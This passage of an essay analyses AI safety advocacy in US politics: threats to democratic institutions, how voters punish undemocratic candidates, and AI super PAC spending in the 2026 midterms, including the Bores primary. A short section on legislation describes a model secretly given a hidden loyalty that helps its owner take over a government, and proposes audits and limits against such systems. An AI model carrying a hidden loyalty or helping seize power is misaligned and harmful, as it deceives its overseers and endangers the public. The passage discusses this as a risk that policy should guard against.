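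Davidson and his co-authors address most of their recommendations to developers and governments, not voters. But elected officials decide which AI systems the army buys, who may inspect them and what happens to a president who defies a court.

### Why safety rules need courts and agencies

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders to suspend a model depend on an honest Secretary of Commerce and on courts that the president obeys. If a president told the secretary to spare a friend's company, the law would fail in an emergency. The law would itself become a threat if he used an order to punish a company that had criticised him and then ignored a judge who ruled against him.

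Congress has often tried to protect regulators from such pressure by limiting the president's power to fire them. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down those protections for the heads of independent agencies. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) found that at least three in four of the political scientists it surveyed consider the decision a threat to democracy. The decision's defenders argue that voters elect a president to run the executive branch, so it is less democratic to have officials he can't remove. Either way, Congress now has fewer ways to make an AI regulator independent.

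Dartmouth's *Legal Experts Say Rule of Law Has Hit a 10-Year Low* (2026) describes a survey in which federal judges, lawyers and law professors saw politicised law enforcement and executive overreach.

However, courts that work well won't always help AI safety. A court could block a frontier AI law, as one blocked Colorado's AI Act. The argument supports judicial independence, so advocates would have to defend it even when they lose in court.

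### The case for a single issue

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an online essay, asks readers to imagine an astronomer who discovers an asteroid that may hit Earth, warns people on television and then posts about zoning in her spare time. Even if she is right about zoning, her audience will start to doubt her warning about the asteroid. AI safety advocates who comment on immigration or the Middle East take the same risk with people who don't already agree with them.

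The essay's main example is climate change. Fossil fuel companies spent decades presenting it as a left-wing cause, and activists helped them by taking up many other left-wing causes. Persuadable Republicans concluded that climate policy was part of a package they disliked. This account may be true, but limits on carbon would have hurt the same industries even if activists had focused only on climate. One reader also pointed out that prospective voters for Reform UK, a party on the British right, are split about evenly on climate action.

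The essay recommends that safety organisations take positions only on AI safety, base any endorsements of candidates on that issue alone, and cultivate champions in both parties. The Senate's 60-vote rule supports working with both parties, because one party rarely holds 60 seats.

A second test could rule out Josh Hawley, one of the Republicans most likely to support a safety law. He was the first senator to announce that he would object to electoral votes from the 2020 presidential election, saying that Pennsylvania had not followed its own election laws. (Democrats had objected to Ohio's votes in 2005.) A group that refused to work with anyone who objected in 2021 would have to find another Republican. A group could instead accept Hawley's vote on a bill without funding his campaign, but he might be less willing to help if its advertisements called him a danger to democracy.

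Some effective altruists think silence is also harmful, because a movement that never publicly discusses the politicians who matter most to its causes will misjudge what the government is likely to do. They cite the 2025 foreign aid cuts, which surprised many people working on global health. A few call stopping Trump the most important task there is. Others reply that spending all the movement's resources on the 2024 election would probably not have changed the result and would have antagonised the winner. A more modest proposal is for some people to study and discuss partisan threats in their own names, while most organisations stay nonpartisan.

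The single-issue essay is compatible with part of the second test. It distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, which a movement needs to achieve its aims, from "hobby" politics, which is everything else. One of the aims it lists is preventing humanity from being fully disempowered. Rules against using AI to seize power serve that aim directly, while a position on postal voting doesn't, even if it is important for other reasons.

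### Whether American democracy has declined

Judging candidates on their respect for democracy also requires some agreement about what threatens it. In July 2026 the 568 political scientists in Bright Line Watch's survey rated American democracy at 60 out of 100 on average. The average had fallen from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025. For comparison, the survey's recent averages were 63 for Poland and 83 for Britain.

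V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy. V-Dem is a Swedish research institute that rates countries with the help of thousands of experts. The US score on its scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025 (with a range of 0.51 to 0.62), the country's largest one-year fall in data going back to 1789. The score fell mainly because experts saw weaker limits on the executive and less freedom of expression. Ratings of how the country runs elections barely changed, partly because V-Dem updates them only in election years.

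In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng question whether such ratings can be trusted. Experts have to judge whether an election was "free and fair", and years of alarming news may have made them harsher. Little and Meng therefore looked at facts that require less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and how often leaders evade term limits. They found little evidence of global decline over the decade to about 2021. But they studied world averages, and they accept that some countries, including Hungary, have become less democratic. Their data also end before Trump's second term.

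Researchers connected with V-Dem tested the claim of bias on 334 of its experts. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) asked a random half about democracy worldwide before asking about the country they knew best. The experts asked about the world first rated the trend in their own country at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The question about the world did make experts significantly more pessimistic about local restaurants. The results are somewhat reassuring about the democracy ratings, but one survey question is a much weaker influence than years of news coverage.

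Bright Line Watch's experts have been too pessimistic before. *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (Langfitt, 2026) reports that they widely expected prominent Republicans to deny the legitimacy of November's results. That didn't happen, and Trump said he would accept them. The United States did well on one of Little and Meng's main measures, whether a ruling party loses and admits it. But Hungary's ruling party also lost in 2026, after years of democratic decline that Little and Meng acknowledge, so a fair result doesn't prove that courts and the press were healthy beforehand.

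Scholars who agree about the past two years disagree about what will happen over the next two. McFaul argues in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* that the Democratic victory ensures any further attempts to undermine democratic institutions will fail. Steven Levitsky of Harvard told Langfitt that he expects Trump to keep trying, but with less success because Democrats will control Congress.

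### The threats conservatives name

The White House rejects the charge. A spokeswoman told NPR that Trump had done more than any other president to ensure free and fair elections. *Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding but Their Bias Is Showing*, from the conservative outlet Liberty Nation, notes that Bright Line Watch's rating fell after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A critic can take this as a sign that the experts were rating Trump's policies. The experts could reply that a president's use of force without asking Congress is relevant to a rating of limits on his power.

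Many Republicans see other threats to democracy. Only 25 per cent of Republicans in Bright Line Watch's July survey thought elections were free of pervasive fraud, down from 50 per cent in February 2025. Before the midterms the administration sued California, claiming that 20,000 people on the state's voter rolls were not citizens, but it offered little evidence, according to GZERO Media's *The blue wave was even bigger than we expected*. Conservatives also point to the prosecutions of Trump while he was running against President Biden, and to federal officials who pressed social media companies to remove posts. In 2023 Colorado's highest court ruled Trump off the ballot, and the US Supreme Court later unanimously reversed the decision.

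Democrats have also bent the rules for advantage. They won 48 of California's 52 House seats, partly because of a map drawn to favour them. The New Republic's *Democrats Won. Democracy Still Hasn’t* (2026) concedes that the map leaves the state's Republicans underrepresented, but defends it as a response to Republican maps in states such as Texas. According to GZERO Media, the New York Times linked people around Alaska's Democratic Senate candidate to a second candidate with the same name as the Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan.

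The evidence for these charges differs. Nobody disputes that the Justice Department indicted James Comey, a former FBI director and critic of Trump, or that Trump tried to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve. People disagree about whether these actions were justified. The charge that election fraud is pervasive is a factual claim, and the recounts, audits and lawsuits that followed the 2020 election did not find pervasive fraud.

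These disagreements make exit polls hard to interpret. Voters who named the state of democracy as their top issue could have been worried about Trump or about fraud.

### How many voters punish undemocratic conduct

*Democracy in America?* (Graham and Svolik, 2020) tested how much voters care about democratic principles when other things are at stake. In August and September 2018, 1,691 Americans each saw 16 pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature and chose one from each pair. The candidates' age, race, profession, party and policies varied at random. In some pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor should ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party. The other candidate had a neutral entry in its place, such as having served on a scheduling committee.

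| Type of contest | Vote share an undemocratic candidate lost |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 11.7 points |
| Two candidates from the same party | 13.3 points |
| Candidates from different parties | 10.4 points |
| Pairs that resemble real elections | 3.5 points |

The last figure is much lower because real candidates usually differ on both party and policy, which gives voters more to lose by switching. Among respondents who had a candidate from their own party, 63.1 per cent chose that candidate when both candidates were neutral, and 54.8 per cent did when their own party's candidate took an undemocratic position, so only about 13 per cent of the candidate's supporters left. Democrats and Republicans were both harsher on the other party's candidates, to about the same degree. Voters also punished extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes more severely than attacks on democratic principles.

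An incident in Montana supports these results. The night before a special House election in 2017, one of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist, after many people had already voted by post. Graham and Svolik compared postal votes with election-day votes and found that voters punished him by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts.

Candidates therefore lose few votes in November by attacking the courts, and probably gain few by defending them. Attacking the courts is riskier in a primary, but because of the double standard, the voters who would punish it most belong to the other party, and in most states they can't take part. A donor who cares about democratic threats can't assume that voters will remove the worst candidates.

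### When two candidates are each strong on one test

Suppose two candidates compete in a primary for a safe House seat. One would make AI audits her first priority but thinks the president should be allowed to ignore judges from the other party. Her rival would always defend the courts but would vote for an AI bill only if his party's leaders asked him to.

A safety law does good only if it passes and officials then enforce it, so its expected value depends on the probability that it passes multiplied by the probability that officials enforce it if it does. These numbers are invented, except the 12 per cent, which comes from the earlier forecast for a bill like Trahan's.

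| Winner | Law passes | Officials enforce it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI champion | 13% | 79% | 10.3% |
| Defender of the courts | 12% | 81% | 9.7% |

The AI champion is slightly ahead even though she weakens enforcement. If the law had already passed, the first column would be 100 per cent for both, and her rival would lead by two points. Supporters of an existing law, such as the Illinois audit requirement, therefore have more reason to care about courts than people still trying to pass one.

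The table leaves out the risk of an AI-enabled seizure of power. The champion's lead is about half a percentage point. If electing her made a seizure 0.01 percentage points more likely than electing her opponent would, he would be the better choice for anyone who thinks a seizure would do more than about 55 times as much harm as the law would do good. Nobody can estimate a difference that small, and a single House member might not affect the risk at all.

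Respect for legal limits should count for more in races for offices that control armed forces or elections. Governors command the National Guard in their states, the president controls the army, and secretaries of state usually run elections. A legislator's position on AI matters more directly to a bill.

The 2028 presidential race is an obvious place to apply both tests. Bright Line Watch's experts expected American democracy to rate 72 in 2032 if a Democrat won, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement won, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement won. These forecasts could again be too gloomy, and an endorsement is a crude guide to how someone would govern. Even so, the forecasts for the two kinds of Republican differ by 18 points, while those for a Democrat and a Republican without Trump's endorsement differ by only 5. If the experts are right, the second test matters most in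 the Republican primary, where a donor can apply it without favouring either party.

Donors who don't trust such calculations can set a minimum standard instead. They would refuse to fund anyone who says that officials may ignore court orders or who rejects a certified election result after the courts have ruled, and would choose among the remaining candidates by their positions on AI policy. The standard should have few conditions. Disqualifying candidates who support partisan district maps, for example, would exclude many Democrats in California and many Republicans in Texas.

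### Laws that serve both aims

Advocates can also reduce both dangers through legislation, without having to grade politicians. In 2025 Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill to protect AI company employees who report dangers or violations of the law. Hawley and several Democrats joined him, and Obernolte and Lieu sponsored the House version. Such a law needs to protect witnesses like an engineer who discovers that a colleague has given a model a hidden loyalty.

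A frontier safety law could also cover seizures of power, but the definition of catastrophic risk in the July text of the FRONTIER Act mostly leaves them out. For example, a model could secretly help its owner take over a government while staying under the owner's control and without killing anyone. Congress could close this gap by requiring auditors to check models for hidden loyalties, although no test can yet reliably rule them out.

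Congress could also limit how the government uses AI. American soldiers must refuse clearly illegal orders, and a statute could bar the armed forces and police from using AI systems that would carry out such orders. The statute could also require agencies to buy from more than one developer and keep records that inspectors and both parties' committee leaders can read. Military officials could reasonably object that a system might refuse a lawful order during a battle, so the rules would need testing first.

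Trump would probably resist limits on his own administration, but sponsors could write them to take effect in January 2029, when he must leave office. Neither party knows who will succeed him, so the double standard that Graham and Svolik found might help, because each party's supporters would think about what the other side could do with the same technology.

Some safety measures could make a seizure of power easier. A single government-run project might guard dangerous models well, but it would give a few officials the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors warn about. An official who can shut down any AI system could also shut down those of the president's opponents. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would create a limited form of that power, so its safeguards should include quick court review and an expiry date for every order.

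## Choosing races and judging the results of 2026

Two donor networks with opposing aims spent heavily on races in 2026. Leading the Future, whose main donors are Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants a single set of light national rules. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit puts Leading the Future's spending on the midterms at $54 million or more and Public First's at over $63 million.

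Federal filings up to 26 October show smaller totals. Leading the Future had spent about $34.8 million directly for or against candidates and Public First about $24.4 million, according to Sledge's analysis. The larger totals probably include the final week, issue advertising and money that the networks passed to other committees. For instance, Public First gave $3 million to a separate committee supporting Scott Wiener in California, according to UA.News.

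### Primary or general election

Sledge's figures add up to $50.7 million in primaries and $8.5 million in general elections. Only 5 per cent of the total went to contested general-election races, according to HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that summarised his analysis. Leading the Future thought it could do more in primaries to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI. That fits the field experiments in which campaign contact persuaded primary voters but hardly anyone in general elections.

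Primaries can also be cheap. On 3 March, three Republicans won House primaries in Texas and North Carolina after Leading the Future spent about $1.75 million in total supporting them. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that this all but guaranteed three new lawmakers friendly to OpenAI. One of the three, Jessica Steinmann, also had President Trump's endorsement, which may have helped her more than the $500,000 the group spent on her.

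A general election is worth the money when the seat is in doubt and the two nominees differ on AI. Florida's 25th district nearly met these conditions. Leading the Future spent over $300,000 on the Democrat Jared Moskowitz before the primary, and Public First's network spent about $1.6 million to help the Republican Scott Singer win his party's nomination, nearly half of it attacking a rival. Moskowitz then beat Singer in November. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks had largely stopped spending on candidates in general elections by then.

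### Champions and access

A donor can support a champion, who will make AI safety a priority and write bills, or likely winners, who may listen to the donor later. Public First was looking for champions when it spent money on Alex Bores in New York and on Wiener. Leading the Future mostly chose likely winners. In the spring it backed Kurt Alme in Montana, Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, who were all running for the Senate with Trump's endorsement, Fox News reported.

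Hern got about $470,000 from Leading the Future and $810,000 from Public First. He can't give both networks the law they want, so at least one of them was paying mainly for access.

The difference between a champion and a contact isn't always clear. Leading the Future called Jay Obernolte a "proven legislative champion" and spent about $260,000 on his primary in June. Seven weeks later he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would make frontier developers hire outside auditors. It would also override several state laws, so Leading the Future may still have been satisfied with its choice.

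### Supporting or attacking

Leading the Future released its first two advertisements in December 2025. One supported Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer running in Texas' 10th district, and the other attacked Bores. Leading the Future (2025) announced that it was supporting candidates who would advance a national framework for AI. The Gober advertisement didn't mention AI. According to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025), it called him a "Trump conservative" and mentioned investing in American technology to beat China. Gober won his primary. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that by mid-March Leading the Future's Republican arm accounted for more than three-quarters of AI groups' spending on Texas congressional races.

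An attack can warn other politicians as well as hurt its target, but it also gives the target publicity and a reason to ask for donations. Supporters of regulation tried attacks too. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC funded partly by teachers' and professors' unions and the Working Families Party, opposed the Democrat Jimmy Gomez in Los Angeles and the Republican Aaron Flint in Montana. UA.News reports that it spent more than $1 million on the two races combined, while Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* says it spent that much on each. Both men lost. The national mood could explain Flint's defeat, which came in a terrible year for Republicans, but not Gomez's, because he lost to a fellow Democrat.

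### Safe or contested seats

An ally who wins a primary in a safe seat can stay in office for a decade, while a contested seat can change hands two years later. Donations also have more effect in safe-seat primaries because turnout is low.

The risk is that the seat isn't safe. In the spring, Fox News described Flint's district as reliably Republican, and Axios listed Laurie Buckhout's North Carolina district among its "red seats". Leading the Future spent more than $500,000 on each candidate, mostly to win the primary. Both won their primaries but lost in November.

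### The New York 12th district primary

Bores was a champion of AI safety running for a safe seat. He was 35, had a master's degree in computer science and had represented the Upper East Side in the State Assembly since 2023. He co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, and co-sponsored bills to pause the building of data centres and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. He had worked for the data company Palantir until 2019, and said he left over its contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Bloomberg News later reported conflicting accounts of his departure, which he disputed.

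He entered the race in October 2025 and raised $1.2 million on the first day, apparently a record for a House candidate, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Much of the money came from people worried about AI. By February, only 12 per cent of his contributions had come from inside the district.

In November 2025 Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was nowhere near the front of the field at the time. Weigel thought the attack boosted Bores's campaign, and Bores told him that the group sounded "terrified".

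The first advertisement against Bores said that his bill would let "dysfunctional bureaucrats" regulate AI, "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. It also claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX, were backing him. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* checked the claim and found it inaccurate. Bores had taken donations from people connected with effective altruism, which Bankman-Fried had funded before his arrest. Later advertisements used Bores's time at Palantir to tie him to ICE, which is unpopular with Manhattan Democrats. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's own donors, co-founded Palantir.

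Published accounts of the money differ mainly because they count different groups.

| Account | For Bores | Against Bores | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR NEWS, from filings | $13.2 million | $8.2 million | Direct spending by the two networks |
| NDTV Profit | $15 million | $8 million | The two networks, probably with some indirect spending |
| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | All groups that favour AI safety rules |

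The last row comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Chris Larsen, co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, had committed $3.5 million to help Bores. Adding that to Public First's $15 million gives $18.5 million, and smaller groups such as Guardrails Alliance could account for the rest.

The two sides of Bores's race had nearly equal money. He had $19 million behind him, and about $18 million went to opposing him or supporting his main rival, Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. That $18 million was made up of $8 million from Leading the Future and $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave to support Lasher. Counting only AI money leaves out Bloomberg's contribution and makes Bores look far better funded than his opposition.

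On 23 June, with 85 per cent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1 per cent, Bores 35 per cent and Jack Schlossberg 11 per cent. If about 90,000 people voted, as the donor Eric Neyman had expected, Bores lost by roughly 3,700 votes.

### Rival explanations for the result

Leading the Future could claim that it had beaten its first target, but it hardly made that claim. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto responded to the result by saying the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

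Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, took this restraint as a sign that Leading the Future knew it had not caused the defeat. He said Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash had lifted him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. The restraint is weak evidence, because after months of bad publicity the group had reason to stay quiet whatever it believed. Bores has blamed AI "oligarchs" for his loss, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. He has also said that their spending raised the profile of AI as an issue, and both claims could be true.

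Calvin's account also leaves out the money that supported Bores. By mid-April, safety groups had spent $3.56 million across all races, according to Transformer's tally (2026). About $1.6 million of that had gone to a House primary in North Carolina, so at most about $2 million could have gone to supporting Bores by then, and roughly $11 million of Public First's direct spending on him came in the last ten weeks. Polls from February or March could therefore help distinguish between the explanations. The backlash and his own campaign probably deserve most of the credit if Bores had already climbed to about 20 per cent, but Public First's advertising probably does if he was still in single digits.

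Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, thought neither network got what it wanted. Public First couldn't claim to have elected a champion, and Leading the Future had helped defeat one supporter of regulation, but another won. He doubted that AI was a top priority for voters. A survey by Blue Rose Research found that AI had grown in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39 issues.

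The simplest explanation for Lasher's win is that he was the favourite from the start and had the support of Bloomberg, Governor Hochul and Jerry Nadler, who was leaving the seat. This explains the result better than the AI-funded attacks on Bores do, since Bores's support rose while the attacks were running. However, the margin was small enough that Bores might have lost because of the $8 million of attacks, even if the earlier publicity had helped him.

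The policy stakes were small relative to the spending. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a pause on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take cues from either. Bores would probably have brought more expertise and spent more time on AI, but both men were likely to vote for an audit law.

On the same day, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI bill the White House had called "unfixable", won his primary for the state Senate after campaigning against AI super PACs. If Leading the Future wanted to frighten other politicians, his win was a bad sign for that effort.

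### Brockman's second $25 million

The attack on Bores may have lost Leading the Future donations, on top of what it spent on advertising. After the New York race, Brockman backed out of his planned second gift of $25 million amid what NDTV Profit calls "massive pushback" from OpenAI's employees. Daily Caller News Foundation, citing the New York Times, dates the withdrawal to September. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, also said he would not give again.

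The planned gift was about three times what the network spent on advertising against Bores, so if the campaign raised the chance of losing the gift by about 33 percentage points, the expected loss would have equaled that spending. Brockman also had other reasons to leave. Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October, so a lack of money didn't keep it out of contested races.

### Wiener, Rutinel and Foushee

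Public First did better with other Democrats. Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was leaving. He had passed more than 100 state laws and was a strong candidate even without Public First's help. The seat is safely Democratic, so the party's national success didn't decide the race. Public First's network spent about $3.5 million supporting him, but it is unclear how much that helped.

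Manny Rutinel helped write Colorado's AI Act of 2024 and made that work central to his campaign. He won Colorado's 8th district, where a Republican had beaten the Democratic incumbent by less than a point in 2024. November's swing was so large that almost any Democrat would probably have won there. His victory shows that a candidate can campaign on AI regulation and win a competitive seat, but it's poor evidence that the issue or Public First's help is why he won.

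The best example of a race that money may have decided is the March primary in North Carolina's 4th district. One of Public First's super PACs spent $1.6 million in the last week to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, against Nida Allam, a county commissioner. Axios reported the next day that Foushee led by little more than 1,000 votes and faced a recount, so Miller and colleagues were wrong to write that she "sailed" to victory. If Public First gained her one vote for every $1,600 it spent, it saved her seat. That is plausible, since $1,600 is more than five times what Neyman had assumed a vote would cost in the New York race, though advertising in the final week can't sway people who have already voted.

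It is less certain that saving Foushee helped the cause. The Nation (2026) pointed out that Allam had promised to take on the AI lobby, so the case for Foushee must rest on her seniority and her place on the commission. After November she promised to demand "federal transparency, accountability, and technical standards" for generative AI.

### The November record

According to an early count in NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed had won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. Two of Leading the Future's races, including the Mississippi Senate race, were still uncalled, so its final win rate is between 85 and 90 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for Public First.

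Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a very different impression. Its summary states that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. This can't be true of Leading the Future's candidates as a whole, because it backed more than 20 Republicans and at most seven of its candidates lost. The claim fits the close races better. Daily Caller News Foundation, citing a report in WIRED, says that most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost, but that it spent most of its money on candidates already expected to win.

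Its biggest general-election bet was Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. In September the network announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in four states, including South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. The spending grew as her seat became less safe. Published figures for her race range from just over $2 million to $4.8 million. The lowest covers only American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, and the highest adds Building the Future, a newer super PAC closely linked to it. Graham got 46.5 per cent and lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who campaigned on phone-free schools and protecting children online.

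### Why win rates mislead

Suppose a network backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 97 per cent chance of winning, and eight in even races. Without any help from the network, the expected number of wins is

40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.5 = 42.8

A result of 41 would then show no gain from the spending, although 85 per cent sounds impressive. It wouldn't show harm either, because luck alone would usually put the total between 39 and 46. These numbers are illustrative and don't reflect Leading the Future's real mix of races.

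Even if the money worked, the total number of wins would barely change. If it raised the chance of winning each evenly matched race from 50 to 60 per cent, the network could expect 0.8 more wins, too few to distinguish from luck. By July, according to CNBC, 25 of the 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future whose primaries were over had won. The one who lost was Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois. The group had spent $1.4 million on him, more than on any other candidate it supported in a primary.

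A group can improve its win rate by backing favourites or candidates with no primary opponent, such as Josh Gottheimer. Public First's lower rate includes Bores, who started well behind, and such a race can be a better use of money than an easy victory. Win rates also give every seat equal weight, although one committee chair who writes an audit law may matter more than ten backbenchers who never mention AI again.

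### The Democratic swing

Democrats won 215 House seats in 2024 and at least 259 in 2026, a change so large that many results had little to do with AI groups. Leading the Future backed Flint and Graham, who lost in seats that Republicans usually hold, and Buckhout, who lost in a district newly redrawn to favour her party. Several Republicans backed by Public First also lost.

Politicians and advocates nonetheless drew lessons about AI. Brad Carson of Public First said Graham's defeat shows that "being pro-data center can't help you". Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite" for a campaign. But Republicans also lost where no AI group had spent anything. Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, according to Miller and colleagues, and Democrats still won nearly all the statewide races. Democrats might have won by more without his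 money, but their wins make it hard to believe that $4.8 million either caused Graham's defeat or could have prevented it.

It would be fairer to compare the candidates a network backed with similar candidates it didn't. Suppose Republicans won a district by six points in 2024, and comparable districts moved ten points towards the Democrats in 2026. Any Democrat should win there by about four points. If the network's candidate wins by five, only the extra point could be due to the network, and it could equally come from a better candidate or a weaker opponent.

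Averaging over many races reduces this noise, but if such predictions are typically off by five points, an average over 17 races still has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. That is probably larger than any effect of the advertising. The method also works only for general elections, where the networks spent little. For primaries, an evaluator would need polls or betting odds from before the spending began.

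### What the winners did next

An election victory can be worth little to the donors who backed the winner. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. WYSU (2026) reported in June that it was funding a PAC behind his campaign. Donalds later came out in favour of state AI regulation, which Leading the Future's donors oppose. His disagreement matters more to them than a House member's would, because a governor can sign or veto AI bills.

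Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, returned to the House after the network spent about $1.1 million supporting him, making him one of its top beneficiaries. After the election, he said that AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids", and called for "federal guardrails". This is more cautious than the network's message but doesn't contradict it, since the network also says it wants federal rules. His votes on preemption and audits will show what he meant by guardrails. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 of support, stayed closer to the network's message by stressing American innovation and competitiveness.

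The same test applies to the winning candidates Public First supported. One of them, Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks, which is firmer evidence than a statement. But a donor would need to know what she would have done without the support. If she was already interested in the subject, Public First helped an existing ally and can't take credit for the bill.

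### Better tests of electoral work

The first improvement is to write down each candidate's chance of winning before spending anything. Adding up those chances gives the number of wins to expect without help. For ten candidates with a 55 per cent chance each, that number is 5.5. Even if the spending had no effect, eight or more would win about one time in ten. Forecasts made after the spending starts are less useful because they already include its effect.

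Donors should also record how the candidate and the main rival are likely to differ on AI, because a campaign's benefit depends on this difference as well as on how much it changes the candidate's chances. By that standard, the New York race was a poor use of the money both networks spent. Public First spent $13 million or more to help elect Bores over Lasher, who would probably also support audits, though with less commitment. Leading the Future spent $8 million to help defeat Bores, with no sign that Lasher would vote differently.

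After the election, the evidence should come from three kinds of record:

- **Bills.** Did the member write or co-sponsor a serious AI bill, and did it get a hearing? A fair comparison is with similar new members whom the network didn't support.
- **Votes.** The useful votes are those that divide a party, such as one on keeping stricter state laws. The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws says almost nothing about any one senator.
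- **Positions.** Donors should compare what the member said before the support, during the campaign and a year after taking office. A change like Donalds's would then be visible even to donors who had expected his loyalty.

None of these tests measures the effect on politicians who weren't in the race. Researchers could look for it by counting the state and federal legislators who sponsored frontier AI bills before and after Bores's defeat. The Hugging Face attack a few weeks later would make the comparison harder to interpret, since it gave legislators another reason to act. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members to be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money. If he is right, sponsorship should rise even among members whom Leading the Future could plausibly attack in 2028.

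It is harder to tell whether a campaign to block a law has worked than whether a campaign to pass one has. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. The network could therefore get much of what it wants if a few senators decline to support a bill. But most bills fail anyway, so the failure of a federal audit law in 2027 would not show that the network's spending worked. It would be better evidence if a senator who had supported audits stopped doing so after the network took an interest in the senator's race.

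If a network had 20 suitable primaries in 2028 and enough money for ten, it could get a fairer comparison by choosing the ten at random. Ten races in each group would be too few to detect a modest change in votes, but the comparison could still show whether the politicians it supported answered its calls, sponsored its bills or changed their positions more often than those it did not support.

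## Managing allies, partisanship and backlash

A network can choose its races well and still make an audit law harder to pass. Its allies may forbid it to compromise, or their causes may crowd out its own. Voters may come to see AI safety as one party's issue, and the network's spending may provoke opponents who would otherwise have stayed out of the debate.

### The fight over the June draft

Safety groups began campaigning against the draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte before its text was public. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Encode, Public Citizen, Demand Progress and others launched a petition asking Trahan not to cosponsor a bill that would override state AI laws. The petition already had over 3,800 signatures from Massachusetts voters, according to MacKenzie's *Voters Warn Trahan*. ARI, whose president Brad Carson also leads Public First, started advertising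 in her district on Monday 1 June, and the draft came out that Thursday.

MASSterList's *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle*, a column hostile to the campaign, describes two advertisements backed by a six-figure sum. One plays "Amazing Grace" over headlines about chatbots, a suicide and a school shooting, then asks viewers to call Trahan. The other moves from 1960s civil rights marches to "AI oligarchs" who want to undo those rights, and claims Trahan is on their side.

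Many others opposed the draft too. The House Democrats' AI commission refused to support it on the day it was released (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, *STATEMENT*, 2026). Two weeks later, more than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU, asked congressional leaders to reject it (Demand Progress, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). ARI helped organise a letter from 203 state legislators, led by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican (Office of State Sen. Michael Moore, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026).

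Anton Leicht, the commentator who liked the draft, thinks the safety groups bet that defeating an early deal would lead to a better one later. They also bet on an alliance against preemption that stretched from the left of the Democratic Party to the populist right. Leicht calls neither choice unreasonable, but argues that most of this alliance would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on frontier models, so the safety groups could not accept it either. He concedes that the draft would probably have failed anyway. He worries more about the next legislator who cares about catastrophic risk but disagrees with the groups on something else, and who has now seen what happened to Trahan.

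The groups had their own reasons. Carson argued that the draft would turn state laws from a minimum into a maximum, so states could not respond to new harms. In a newspaper article he accepted that the draft left many state rules on deployed AI in place, but thought this wasn't enough. The state legislators feared that companies would use the clause in court against other laws. For example, a developer may have to retrain a chatbot to comply with a state law against chatbots encouraging self-harm, and could then argue that the law regulates "development".

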